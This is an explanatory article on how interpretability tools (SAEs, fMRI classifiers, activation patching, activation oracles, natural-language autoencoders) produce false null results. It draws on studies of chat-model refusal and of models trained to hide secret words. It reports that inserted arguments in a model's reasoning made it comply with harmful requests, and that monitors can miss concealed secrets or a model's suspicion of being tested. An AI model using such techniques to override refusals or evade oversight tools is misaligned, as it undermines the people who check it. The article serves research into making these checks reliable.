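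In feature absorption, the feature for a specific word absorbs a more general one. This doesn't change the hidden state, which lies as far along the direction s as before, so a linear probe for the first letter still succeeds.

*A is for Absorption* (2024) studied this in Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models. First letters make good known content because anyone can check them from the spelling. The study first looked for the SAE features that represent each letter, using a linear probe limited to k features at a time. Raising k from one to two sharply improved the probe for L but not for N. The SAE had therefore split "starts with L" between two features, so a researcher who watched only one of them would miss some L-words.

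Absorption refers to the cases that remain after accounting for such splits, where none of a letter's features activate on a word but a linear probe on the hidden state identifies the letter correctly. The study compared SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 features and found more absorption in wider SAEs and in those that use fewer features at a time. A researcher who gets a null result from a small SAE and switches to a larger one may therefore make this problem worse.

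A feature's average sensitivity can hide absorption. A "starts with S" feature might activate on 90% of S-words but never on "short". Testing it on "short" in twenty different sentences would then produce twenty false nulls, and treating them as independent evidence would make the letter's absence seem almost certain. The right positive control is a large set of different words whose first letter a linear probe can detect, with the feature's sensitivity reported for each word. A single word on which the probe always detects the letter and the feature never activates is enough to reveal the false null.

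An SAE may also have no feature for the content. Its approximation of a hidden state always leaves a remainder, the difference between the true state and the approximation, and no feature represents what is in this remainder. To check whether the content is there, researchers can train the same type of linear probe separately on the original states, the approximations and the remainders. If the probes detect the content in the original states and the remainders but not in the approximations, the SAE has left it out.

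If the probe finds the content in the approximations, it may be spread over several features. An SAE might represent the circle of weekdays with seven features, one per day, so a search for a single "day of the week" feature would fail. A spike-in test can help find both problems by showing which features respond to the added vector and how much of the vector ends up in the remainder.

### Brain scans that missed the identity of a face

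Neuroscientists have met the same problem with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in blood oxygen that follow the activity of neurons. For his doctoral thesis, *Studying Conscious and Unconscious Vision with fMRI*, Dubois (2013) used it to look for parts of the human brain that respond to a familiar person in any form, such as a picture or a written name. He found no significant evidence of them, even in regions where electrodes in patients had detected neurons that respond this way. After several such null results, he decided to test the method on content he could verify.

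Macaque monkeys have patches of cortex that respond mainly to faces. Dubois used other researchers' recordings of individual neurons in these patches, made while three monkeys looked at photographs of 25 people from eight angles. The data came from 68 neurons in two middle patches, 105 in a patch further forward called AL, and 159 in AM, which is further forward still. Linear classifiers could identify both the viewpoint and the person from the neurons in all three regions. On a smaller set of 20 pictures, of four men from five angles, the man could be identified almost perfectly from the AM neurons.

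Two other monkeys then saw these 20 pictures in a scanner. Each voxel, a cube of the scan one millimetre wide, combined the activity of many neurons. The same kind of classifier could identify the viewpoint better than chance in all three regions of both monkeys. In AL it confused left and right profiles, as the classifier on individual neurons had. But it could not identify whose face was shown from the scans of AM.

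Dubois, de Berker and Tsao (2015) reached the same conclusion in the published version of the study, *Single-Unit Recordings in the Macaque Face Patch System Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA*. Multivariate pattern analysis (MVPA) trains classifiers on many voxels at once. According to the blogger Neuroskeptic's summary, *Single-Unit Recordings Reveal Limitations of fMRI MVPA?*, this version showed the faces of five men from five viewpoints, and it recorded neurons in four monkeys and scanned five. Only one monkey had both kinds of recording.

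The scans detected viewpoint, which served as a positive control. This showed that the scanner and classifiers worked and that the researchers had found the right patches, but not that the scans could detect identity.

In his thesis, Dubois examined three possible reasons for the difference. The first, noise, didn't seem to be the main one, because the signal from AM in one monkey was about as clear as in the other monkey's middle patches and AL, where the classifier could read viewpoint. The second was that too few neurons responded to each identity, but responses to identity were no sparser than responses to viewpoint. The third was the arrangement of the neurons, which did differ. In AL, neurons within a millimetre of each other tended to prefer the same viewpoints, but their preferences for identity were no more alike than expected by chance.

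Neurons can carry information that is hard to detect in a voxel's overall response. Suppose a voxel contains 10,000 neurons, and each responds to only one of two stimuli. If they all prefer the same stimulus, the voxel responds strongly to it and not at all to the other. If each neuron's preference is random, about 5,000 respond to each stimulus, and the two responses typically differ by only about 100 neurons, or 2%. A classifier on individual neurons can tell the stimuli apart equally well in both cases, but a classifier on voxels has to detect that 2% difference in the second.

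Clustering may not be the full explanation. In AM, neighbouring neurons had only weakly similar preferences for both viewpoint and identity, yet the scans still revealed viewpoint. The neurons and the scans in the thesis also came from different animals, but Dubois had recordings of 28 AM neurons from one of the scanned monkeys, and these carried information about both viewpoint and identity.

The electrode recording served as the control that exposed the false null, by showing that identity was present in the patches where the scans missed it. Researchers who have only scans would need known content that depends on scattered neurons. Viewpoint in AL is unsuitable because it does not depend on them. Researchers could also spread a simulated identity signal randomly over artificial voxels, add realistic noise and check whether the classifier can recover the signal.

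Dubois also tried a scanning method called adaptation, which relies on neurons responding less when the same stimulus is repeated. A patch that distinguishes faces should respond more to a series of different people than to one person shown repeatedly. The method gave no consistent sign of identity or viewpoint, although the neurons carry both. Because it had missed viewpoint, which the other scans could read, Dubois did not treat its null on identity as evidence that the patch lacked identity information, and suspected that the experiment was too small.

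## How can the layer, token position or outcome chosen produce a false null?

A tool that can read the content may still find nothing if the researcher applies it to the wrong token or layer. An intervention can also seem to do nothing because the researcher measured an outcome that had no room to change. Orion Reblitz-Richardson ran into both problems while studying how chat models refuse harmful requests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines which information in the hidden states leads to a refusal. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, by the same author, describes the measurements that went wrong during that work.

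The evidence comes from only one author's research programme and four models with public weights: GPT-OSS-20B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. Each failure appeared on only one or two of them, sometimes in samples of seven to ten requests. The two papers share data, so they aren't independent evidence, and neither reports a replication by an outside group. They also include only the failures that someone noticed.

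### Projection onto a subspace

One question was whether the direction that marks a refusal lies in the subspace a model uses for moral content. A subspace contains every vector you can build by adding multiples of a few chosen directions. Projecting a vector onto a subspace keeps the part inside it and drops the rest. The projection score is the length of the part kept divided by the length of the original vector.

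For example, the vector (3, 4, 12) has length 13. Its projection onto the subspace of the first two coordinates is (3, 4, 0), which has length 5, so the score is 5/13, or about 0.38. A vector inside the subspace scores 1, and one at right angles to it scores 0.

Whether 0.38 is high depends on what a random direction would score. If all d dimensions of a space vary equally, a random direction scores about √(k/d) on a subspace built from k directions. For two directions in three dimensions, that is 0.82, so 0.38 is low. In the 4,096 dimensions of OLMo's hidden states, the random score would be only 0.02, and 0.38 would be very high.

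Hidden states vary far more in some directions than in others, so Reblitz-Richardson drew random directions with the same pattern of variation and used the 95th percentile of their scores as the baseline. A direction's score had to exceed this baseline by 0.05 to count as overlapping with the subspace.

The moral subspace has three directions, each from a different dataset. Each direction is the difference between the average hidden states on morally loaded and neutral texts. Projecting any one of them onto the other two serves as a positive control and should give a high score, because all three represent moral content.

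### A position where known moral content looked random

On OLMo, this control worked when Reblitz-Richardson averaged the hidden states over the words of the text. The known moral directions scored 0.52 to 0.64, against a baseline of about 0.27. At the formatting token just before the model's answer, which both papers call the decision site, the same directions scored 0.40 to 0.47, against a baseline of 0.557. A low score for refusal at this token could not show that refusal has nothing to do with moral content, because directions known to represent moral content failed the same test.

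The cause was that hidden states at the decision site vary in only a few directions. The participation ratio measures how many:

PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Each λ is the variance of the hidden states along one of their principal directions, which are perpendicular. If four directions each have a variance of 25, the ratio is 100²/2,500, or 4. If the variances are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the ratio is about 1.06, because almost all the variation is along one direction.

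OLMo's decision site had a participation ratio of 14.7, compared with 40 to 63 on the words of the text. Three directions cover a large part of a space this narrow. The formula for a random direction gives √(3/14.7), or 0.45, about what the known moral directions scored. The other three models had similarly narrow decision sites, with ratios between 8.6 and 10.2. *A Low-Rank Subspace Analysis of LLM Interventions* (2026) provides some independent support, as it also found that the hidden states behind refusals vary in few directions, and that this depends on the layer.

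At first, Reblitz-Richardson rejected any position with a participation ratio below 30. This rule fails in small samples, because the ratio cannot exceed the number of texts minus one. With 64 texts, even some positions on the words of the text had ratios of only 22 to 29. The revised rule compares the ratio with that of shuffled data, in which each coordinate keeps its variance but loses its correlations with the others. At all four decision sites, the ratio was only 4% to 8% of the shuffled ratio.

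The revised rule can also reject a usable position. The participation ratio at GPT-OSS's decision site was 8%, yet the model's known moral directions scored 0.53 there, above the baseline of 0.48. A low participation ratio is therefore a reason to run the positive control at that position, and its result should determine whether the position is used.

Reblitz-Richardson replaced the failed test with the cosine between the refusal direction and a direction for moral judgment, both read at the decision site. A cosine is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. On OLMo it was 0.10, against a random baseline of 0.41. This is consistent with two unrelated directions and doesn't rule out a moderate overlap, so the papers' interpretation of it as active separation between refusal and judgment goes too far. In a channel with 15 equally important dimensions, about 29% of random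 pairs have a cosine within 0.10 of zero. With the 0.05 margin, the measure would also have missed a true cosine of 0.3.

### A random baseline close to the maximum

A baseline can also be so high that no result could exceed it. In some models, a few coordinates of the hidden state take enormous values, called massive activations. Random directions with the same pattern of variation as the hidden states then point almost entirely along those coordinates. These directions all score high on any subspace that includes those coordinates, and so does the baseline.

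*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* reports an extreme case on Qwen, where the baseline for the moral subspace was 0.92, so a direction would have needed a score of 0.97 to count as overlapping. The table compares the three models in which Reblitz-Richardson examined the problem. Standardizing means dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation so that all coordinates vary equally.

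| Model | Variance in the largest coordinate | Baseline | Participation ratio | After standardizing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | 1.4% | 0.26 | 43 | 94 |
| Llama | 32% | 0.36 | 1.5 | 89 |
| Qwen | 59% | 0.92 | 1.0 | 39 |

The problem was visible in the baseline, because scores can't exceed 1. Standardizing spreads the variation over many directions again, so a random direction no longer scores high automatically. Reblitz-Richardson tested standardizing on OLMo, which has no massive activations, and reached the same conclusion with and without it.

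Another repair is to remove the largest coordinates, but this can lead to the opposite conclusion from standardizing. In one test with Qwen, refusal scored 0.20 after standardizing, above the controls at 0.10. After removal it scored 0.21, below the controls at 0.45 to 0.55. Reblitz-Richardson recommends changing the prompt format or token position when the two repairs give conflicting results. Standardizing can also flatten real differences in how much the directions vary.

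Standardizing also does not widen a narrow channel. At OLMo's decision site, where no coordinate dominates, the baseline was still 0.52 after standardizing. Massive activations depend on token position. Llama's large coordinate dominates on the words of the text but not at the decision site, so researchers have to check for the problem at the token they read.

A baseline can also be too easy to beat. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) compares removing a learned subspace with removing a random one of the same dimension. In a model with 5,120 dimensions, a random ten-dimensional subspace contains about 0.2% of a typical hidden state's squared length, whereas the learned one contains much more. If removing the learned subspace has a larger effect, the reason may be its content or just that its removal takes away more of the hidden state. The paper acknowledges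 that it didn't run a control to separate these explanations.

### An outcome with no room to move

Activation patching can fail in a similar way when the measured outcome is already at its limit. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of matched requests, one harmful and one harmless, and copied hidden states from one run into the other. On OLMo, this lowered the refusal score by 0.083 on average. On Llama, the patch seemed not to work, since some changes were positive and others negative, with a median of +0.029 and a standard deviation of 0.31.

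The same patch did shift Llama's moral judgment score consistently, with a confidence interval that excluded zero, so the copied states had an effect. Llama was already refusing 83% to 100% of the harmful requests, which left its refusal score little room to change. The scatter also grew with the severity of the requests, as Reblitz-Richardson would expect if saturation were the cause. The moral judgment result alone would not have shown that saturation explained the null result for refusal, because refusal and judgment might depend on different parts of the hidden state.

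Reblitz-Richardson found from a power table, which lists the minimum detectable effect at each sample size, that collecting more pairs on Llama would not have helped. The ratio with the confidence interval from −2.3 to 4.9 divided the change in refusal from patching only the moral subspace by the change from patching the full hidden state. The full patch barely moved refusal in a consistent direction, so the denominator was close to zero. On OLMo, the power table showed that about 140 pairs would resolve a comparison that 42 pairs had left open.

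The remedy for Llama was a set of 36 pairs with requests that the model refused about half the time, so the refusal score had room to change. Adding harmful content to these requests raised the score by 0.142 (95% confidence interval 0.086 to 0.212).

A null on GPT-OSS had a similar cause. GPT-OSS writes out its reasoning before answering, so Reblitz-Richardson inserted arguments into that reasoning. Arguing that a harmless request was harmful made the model refuse in 7 of 7 cases, but arguing that a harmful request was harmless made it comply in 0 of 7. Reasoning seemed able to push the model only towards refusing.

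Two details made this doubtful. The bootstrap confidence interval for the difference between the two directions had zero width, which happens when all the cases within each group have the same result, even if the groups are small. The model also refused all the harmful requests from the start, whereas its responses to the harmless ones had room to change. Borderline requests would have been a fairer test, but GPT-OSS's refusals were nearly all-or-nothing, and only 5.6% of the harmful requests fell in the middle range.

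Reblitz-Richardson therefore used a series of arguments from weak to strong. The strongest made the model comply with 6 of 10 harmful requests, and with 5 of 10 when the test was repeated. If the model's response to each of the 7 requests in the first test had also had a 60% chance of changing, the chance of seeing no changes would be less than 1 in 500. The first null was therefore probably due to the arguments or requests used, not bad luck.

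The graded test also included a continuous measure of how far the hidden state lay along the refusal direction. The hidden state moved steadily towards compliance as the arguments got stronger, but it moved just as far along about one in five random directions. Reblitz-Richardson therefore counts only the changed answers as evidence.

An average can also hide changes that cancel out. When Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from one layer of OLMo, 50 of 100 decisions changed, but the refusal rate rose only from 62% to 78%, because the model newly refused 33 requests and newly complied with 17. If those two numbers had been equal, the refusal rate would have stayed the same and the removal would have seemed to do nothing.

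### Measures and shortcuts that hide an effect

In *Gathered, Not Admitted*, Mazaheri (2026) independently found that the choice of measure can hide an effect. Mazaheri gave Qwen3.6-27B a short passage and a table matching languages with symbols, then asked for the symbol of the passage's language. Mazaheri used the Jacobian lens to read the language from the hidden states at the question, and scored the result by the correct word's percentile rank among the model's 248,320 tokens. Words ranked 1st and 25th differ by only 0.0001 on this scale, but by about 1.4 on a base-10 logarithmic scale of rank.

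Mazaheri then copied hidden states from a run with a passage in another language and measured how much the other language's rank improved. On the logarithmic scale, the effect of copying at layer 39 was 25 to 38 times the largest effect at any shallower layer tested. On the percentile scale, the ratio was only 1.1 to 2.7, and every confidence interval included 1. A researcher who used only percentiles would have found no evidence that copying at layer 39 had a larger effect than copying at the shallower layers.

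Counting changed answers can hide an effect too. Copying only the output of layer 39's attention made the model give the other language's symbol in 1 of 80 pairs, while copying the full hidden state did so in 29. Yet the attention output raised that symbol's score about a seventh as much as the full state did, which was rarely enough to change the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore recommends using several measures, including at least one continuous measure such as the difference between two answers' logits.

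Attribution patching, a faster substitute for activation patching, has a saturation problem of its own. It doesn't rerun the model for each patch. Instead, it uses gradients to estimate what each patch would do, as if the model responded in a straight line. This fails when an attention weight, which controls how much one token draws on another, is close to 0 or 1. Suppose the weight depends on a score x through

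a = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

At x = 10, the weight is 0.99995 and its gradient is 0.000045. If a patch lowers x by 12, the straight-line estimate of the fall in weight is 0.0005, but the actual fall is 0.88, to 0.12.

*AtP* (2024) found many false negatives of this kind, especially among the queries and keys that determine attention. To avoid them, it calculates the new attention weights exactly and uses the straight-line estimate only for the rest of the model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a correction for curvature. This correction reduced the median error by 10% to 30% across three models when applied only to the 7% to 19% of components that a warning score flagged. Running the full patch on a sample of the components that seem to have no effect would directly check for false nulls.

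### A layer after the decision

One null result on Llama, from the borderline requests, remains unexplained. Adding harmful content raised refusal, but removing it changed the score by only −0.014 (confidence interval −0.084 to 0.052). The model refused about half of these requests, so the score could have fallen.

Reblitz-Richardson had measured this at layer 16. Repeating the patch at earlier layers gave effects of −0.12 at layer 8, −0.11 at layer 12 and −0.20 at layer 14, and all three confidence intervals excluded zero. Llama's refusal appears to be largely determined before layer 16, so removing the harmful content there comes too late. On OLMo, the same intervention still had a clear effect of −0.62 at layer 16.

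Before this layer-by-layer test, the null had led to a false claim about how the two models differ. Reblitz-Richardson compared the two directions of change with

A = (|adding| − |removing|) / (|adding| + |removing|)

At layer 16, this is (0.142 − 0.014)/(0.142 + 0.014), or 0.82, for Llama and −0.20 for OLMo. Llama's refusals therefore looked like a latch that closes easily but doesn't open. At layer 12, the values were −0.28 for Llama and −0.54 for OLMo. The gap between the models was about 1.03 at layer 16 but only 0.26 at layer 12, and without a confidence interval, we can't tell whether the remaining 0.26 is real.

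Reblitz-Richardson recommends reporting the depth of every result relative to the model's decision point, and comparing models at a layer before that point. The rule is sensible, but the numbers supporting it are rough. The same kind of intervention at Llama's layer 12 gave an effect of −0.11 in one run and −0.57 in another. Reblitz-Richardson also acknowledges that choosing layer 12 over other layers between 8 and 14 was partly arbitrary.

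The effect of a patch can also depend on how far into the answer it is applied. *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment* (2026) copied hidden states from correct answers into runs that were producing false ones. This corrected 29.2% of the false answers at the first step of writing, but only 12.5% at the third. The reverse patch, from false answers into correct ones, worked equally well at any step. Testing correction only at the third step would therefore have underestimated its effect by more than half, even though the reverse patch showed that patching still worked there.

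### Information moves between tokens

A patch can also fail because the information is at a different token in that layer. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) found that in layers 0 to 19 of a 36-layer model, patching mattered mostly at the words that stated a goal, while in layers 20 to 35 it mattered mostly at the last token. Between layers 20 and 27, the effect of patching the last token rose from less than 10% to about 80% of its maximum possible size. A researcher who patched that token at layer 10 would have found almost no effect.

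*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) reports and explains such a null. Its prompts told a model not to use a certain word. Patching a single position at layers 0 to 17 changed the word's probability by less than 0.01, because later layers could still read the instruction from other tokens. Patching the same position from layer 18 onward did have an effect. *Line of Sight* (2025) studied a model that describes images and found that erasing the hidden states of all image tokens in early layers ruined the descriptions. Erasing them after layer 12 made almost no difference, because the model had already moved the information it needed elsewhere.

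Mazaheri's experiment shows that a patch can be applied at too early or too late a layer. If the copied states carry the other language, the model should look up that language in the original table and give its symbol. This didn't happen up to layer 33. It began at layer 36 and was strongest from layers 39 to 45. By layer 48, the patch disrupted the task so badly that accuracy fell from 92% to 19%, and getting the other language's symbol was no longer evidence that the patch had transferred only the language.

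The early nulls didn't mean that the copied states lacked the language. Mazaheri tracked the language through later layers and found that a copy made at layer 33 disappeared, while about half the effect of a copy made at layer 36 survived. The original passage was still in the prompt, so later layers may have read it again and overwritten the copy. Mazaheri considers this the most likely explanation but didn't test it. A test would have required hiding the passage after the patch.

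The number of patched tokens mattered too. Patching only the last token produced the other symbol 2.5 percentage points more often than a typical wrong answer, a difference within the noise. Patching the last twelve tokens raised the difference to about 34 points.

If single-layer patches have no effect anywhere, the process may be spread over many layers. *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) found an average effect of about zero at every depth of LLaMA-2 13B, and states that this result can't distinguish a distributed process from a localized one that the test missed. Patching several consecutive layers together could help. But *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) warns that doing so can exaggerate how localized an effect is, and recommends it only when single layers have small effects.

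### Choosing where to read without searching for a lucky result

The best layer to probe also differs between models. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) trained probes to detect false answers and found that the best layer was 9% of the way through GPT-2 Small but 85% of the way through Qwen2.5-7B. A layer that works on one model may therefore give a false null on another.

The best token also varies. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024) found that information about whether an answer is correct is strong right after the question, weakens as the model writes, and peaks at the words that contain the answer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the common assumption that this information is always at the last token, such as the full stop after "Boston is in the US." It adds that nobody knows the right position in advance.

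The choice of token position sometimes hardly matters. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026), probes for a model's preferences did about equally well at three tokens between the user's request and the answer. Averaging over the words of the request worked less well on Gemma-3-27B, the only model on which it was tested.

A probe's success at a layer doesn't show that an intervention will work there. In *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026), probes on Qwen2.5-7B reached an AUROC of about 0.96 throughout layers 16 to 22, but adding a correcting vector produced a net gain of only 13 cases at layer 16 and 46 at layer 20. A failed intervention at layer 16 would therefore be poor evidence that the information was missing.

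Researchers need a positive control for each layer and method. To test its method of removing features, *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* removed directions that should clearly affect one concept. The test detected the effect every time at layer 8 of the model Pythia-160m, but only 79% of the time at layer 4. At layer 8 of the larger Pythia-410m, it detected the effect 7% of the time. In 93% of the cases there, the removal hurt other predictions more than those about the concept, so the control had failed and the test's sensitivity at that layer remained unknown.

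*Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) applies a similar rule to patching. It treats a model's results as exploratory unless the model passes a check called identity recovery at least 80% of the time. Phi-3.5 and Llama-3-8B passed with 100% and 90%. Qwen2.5-7B failed with 67%, but the 14-billion-parameter version later passed with 85%, so a control on one model size can't replace a control on another, even within the same family.

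Testing every layer reduces the risk of missing the right one but increases the risk of a false positive. If a model has 32 layers and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, independent tests would produce at least one false positive 81% of the time. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the real figure is lower, but it can still be far above 5%. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) acknowledges this kind of risk, because its choice of layers depended partly on which ones showed the behaviour under study most clearly.

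Mazaheri chose the probe's layer on part of the training data, then repeated the whole search with shuffled labels. The search raised the chance score from 5% to 9%, still far below the 57.5% to 80.8% that the probe reached with the real labels. Researchers who report a null after such a search should run their positive control through the same search, because the higher chance score makes weak content harder to detect.

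The choice of which examples supply the copied states in patching is also arbitrary, and it can change which components appear significant. In an object-tracking task, Mazaheri tested 42 components of the model four times, changing only this choice each time. The tests found 21, 19, 15 and 23 significant components, and only 14 were significant all four times. Most of the unstable results came from single attention heads with very small effects. A null result for one of those heads could therefore become significant if the same examples were randomly paired in a different way.

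## Can a tool that describes activations in words miss content it was given?

An activation verbalizer can miss content that another tool reads from the same hidden states. Training a verbalizer on a particular model can make it worse at reporting that model's secret. A verbalizer can also give the right answer without reading it from the hidden states. If this happens on positive controls, the verbalizer looks more sensitive than it is, so its null results seem like stronger evidence than they are.

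### How researchers train activation oracles

An activation oracle answers questions about hidden states, so its training data consist of hidden states, questions and correct answers. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers built such a dataset, called LatentQA:

1. They had a commercial language model write a control prompt, which gives the model under study a known property, such as a goal or a persona.
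2. They ran the model on this prompt and saved its hidden states.
3. They had the commercial model write a question about the property, together with the correct answer.
4. They gave the saved states and the question to a second model and trained it to produce the answer.

In one example, the prompt asks for a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The question is how the assistant engages the user, and the correct answer mentions the paradoxes.

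The oracle often starts as a copy of the model it reads. In the version that Bersia and Gaintseva used, the oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens, and they add one saved state to the oracle's own hidden state at each placeholder. Training then raises the value of

log P(answer | question, hidden states)

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained oracles on a more varied set of tasks. They report that these oracles also worked on data unlike their training data and matched or beat other interpretability methods at uncovering hidden properties of models.

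An oracle is trained only on questions whose answers researchers already know. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a core limitation, because the oracle has to generalise from this narrow set to everything else. If no training question depends on a certain fact, an oracle that ignores the fact scores as well as one that can report it.

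### How natural language autoencoders learn to describe a state

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions or answers. It has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbalizer turns a hidden state h into a short text z, and the reconstructor turns that text back into a vector, R(z). Training reduces the average squared distance between the original and the copy:

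error = E[‖h − R(z)‖²]

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the verbalizer and the reconstructor in two stages. In the first stage, they had Claude Opus 4.5 read snippets of text and summarise what a model would be thinking about at the end of each one. They trained the verbalizer to produce these summaries from the hidden states, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. Without the first stage, the verbalizer wrote nonsense.

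The second stage uses reinforcement learning. The verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state, and it gets a higher reward for a description the more closely the reconstructor can reproduce that state from it. The reconstructor trains on the same descriptions at the same time. A penalty keeps the verbalizer from drifting too far from its starting point.

The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

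FVE = 1 − error / E[‖h − h̄‖²]

Here h̄ is the average hidden state, so the FVE is 0 for a reconstructor that always outputs the average and 1 for a perfect one. The FVE was about 0.3 to 0.4 after the first stage and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, so a description can reach that score and still miss a fact. Suppose a model's suspicion that it is being tested shifts its hidden state along one direction, and that this direction accounts for 1% of the variance. Omitting the suspicion from the description lowers the FVE by at most 0.01. But in a model with 4,096 dimensions, this direction has about 40 times the variance of an average one, so a linear probe might read it easily. The descriptions are also limited to fewer than 500 tokens in this work, so they may leave out facts that help reconstruction only a little in favor of facts that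 help more.

The objective also does not require a description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text degenerated into gibberish while the FVE rose. The finished autoencoders seem to rely on the ordinary meaning of the descriptions, since paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly.

### Training an oracle on a model can hide that model's secret

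Bersia and Gaintseva tested whether an oracle gets better at reading a model if it trains on that model's hidden states. They used 20 Taboo models, each trained to conceal a secret word. The models covered every combination of five words (book, flag, leaf, moon and wave), two kinds of behaviour and two training mixtures. Cooperative models give hints, while strict models refuse attempts to extract the secret. The training mixture was either all Taboo conversations or half Taboo and half ordinary ones.

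They recorded each model's hidden states in five situations: giving a hint, responding to demands for the word, giving a fixed reply such as "I understand", thinking about the word without revealing it, and answering an unrelated question. They then asked the oracles, "What is the secret word in this text?"

The oracles had the same training data and procedure, and differed only in which model supplied the hidden states. The base oracle was trained on states from the original Qwen3-8B, and each of the others on states from one Taboo model. The table shows the results for cooperative models trained only on Taboo conversations. The language model Claude Sonnet judged whether a wrong word was a close associate, such as "tree" for "leaf". The last column shows the result of applying Bayes' rule to the exact answers, again with a prior of 0.5 and an assumed specificity of 0.95.

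| The oracle trained on | Exact word | Exact word or close associate | Chance of presence after a null |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% | 6% |
| A Taboo model with another secret | 71% | 86% | 23% |
| A Taboo model with the same secret | 35% | 51% | 41% |

The oracle with the most relevant training was the worst at finding the secret. Bersia and Gaintseva describe these figures as averages over all five situations, although 94% looks high for an average that broad. In the easiest situation, hints, the base oracle found the exact word 93% of the time across both training mixtures. On strict models, all the oracles did worse and differed less from each other, but training on the same secret still gave no reliable advantage.

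The blind spot was specific to the word. When reading models that held a secret word, the "leaf" oracle gave "leaf" a lower probability than it gave most other secrets. Bersia and Gaintseva also trained models with two secrets, "leaf" and "moon". On these models' hidden states, the "leaf" oracles gave "leaf" a low probability and "moon" a much higher one, and the "moon" oracles did the reverse.

A positive control with a different word would therefore have missed the problem. A researcher who tested the oracles on other secrets would have estimated their sensitivity at 71% and concluded that, after a null result, there was a 23% chance that the word was present. For the word in question, that chance was actually 41%.

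One plausible cause is that the oracle learned to ignore traces of the secret word, because every hidden state in its training carried some trace of the word but the word was never the answer to a training question. Bersia and Gaintseva suggest that training can produce blind spots like this, but they didn't test this explanation.

Their result also complicates an obvious response to the null results of Donnelly and colleagues, which is to retrain the oracle on the fine-tuned model. Retraining would allow for a changed encoding, but it could also create a new blind spot for the content they were looking for.

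### Was the word still there?

The base oracle could usually name the secret from the hidden states, which is the best evidence that they contained it. Bersia and Gaintseva also looked for the secret inside the oracles that had failed. They trained linear probes on the oracles' own hidden states at layer 33 to identify which of the five secrets the Taboo model had. When the cooperative and strict models were responding to requests for hints, the probes were right about 93% of the time for the fine-tuned oracles and 94% for the base oracle, compared with 20% for guessing.

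They then applied the output layer to the same states, as the logit lens does, to see how highly the oracle ranked the secret word. The table gives the median rank for cooperative models giving hints, where rank 1 is the top of the vocabulary.

| Secret word | Base oracle | Oracles trained on other secrets | Oracle trained on this secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| book | 1 | 1 to 34 | 97 |
| flag | 1 | 1 to 13 | 247 |
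| leaf | 3 | 15 to 367 | 8,788 |
| moon | 1 | 1 to 29 | 267 |
| wave | 2 | 7 to 48 | 252 |

Bersia and Gaintseva conclude that the oracle still represents the word but doesn't pass it on to its output. To find out where this happens, they undid the changes that fine-tuning had made to groups of the oracle's layers. Undoing them in layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of the secret word the most, while undoing them in the early layers didn't help.

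The probes are weaker evidence than their scores suggest because, like the probes on the Taboo models' own hidden states, they may have learned to recognise individual fine-tuned models instead of the secret. For the Taboo models' own states, Bersia and Gaintseva also trained probes on one kind of model and tested them on other kinds, and they report that the probes could still read the secret in many of these tests. This is better evidence because the test models were different fine-tuned copies from the ones used to train the probes, though models with the same secret still share much of their training data.

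The probes inside the oracles may also have succeeded without detecting the secret word. According to the paper, the Taboo model's states enter the oracle at layer 18, yet a probe at layer 4 was already about 98% accurate for hints. If that description is right, the layer-4 probe must have used something other than the injected states. It could have used the words of the oracle's answer, because the probes read the hidden states at those words. For example, if an oracle always answered "tree" for the "leaf" models, a probe could identify those models even if the oracle didn't represent "leaf" at all. The experiment that undid the fine-tuning avoids this problem because it measured the probability of the secret word itself.

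The study shows that a verbalizer can lose most of its sensitivity to one concept while remaining fairly good at finding others. It covers one base model, five words and one way of training oracles, so it doesn't show how common this is.

### Testing autoencoders on things the model can't report

Bazzani and Mossing looked for similar gaps in natural language autoencoders. They trained theirs on Qwen3-8B, and the basic version reads a single token at layer 24. To get known content that the model doesn't readily state, they chose three facts about authors that help to predict the next word but that a chatbot rarely has to mention:

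- the age group of a blogger, from 901 posts
- the period in which someone wrote a piece of prose between 1700 and 1920, from 996 excerpts
- the native language of someone writing in English, from 849 essays and nine languages

The experiment excluded documents that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B was asked for each fact in 32 different wordings, with either the document or the autoencoder's descriptions of hidden states from that document. For almost every wording, the model was more accurate with the descriptions. Questioning a model can therefore miss information that a verbalizer extracts from the same model's hidden states.

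This kind of control depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model than Qwen3-8B, was far more accurate from the text alone, which leaves less for an autoencoder to add. Before using the test on another model, researchers have to check that the model can't reliably report the facts when asked.

### Layer, position and averaging

The autoencoder also missed content when it read the wrong layer. On six Taboo models, it named the secret word more reliably from an early layer than from layer 24. The same had been true of artificially added concepts. Bazzani and Mossing built a second version that reads the same token at all layers from 8 to 35. This version was more sensitive to both the secret words and the added concepts, and did about as well or better on the other tests.

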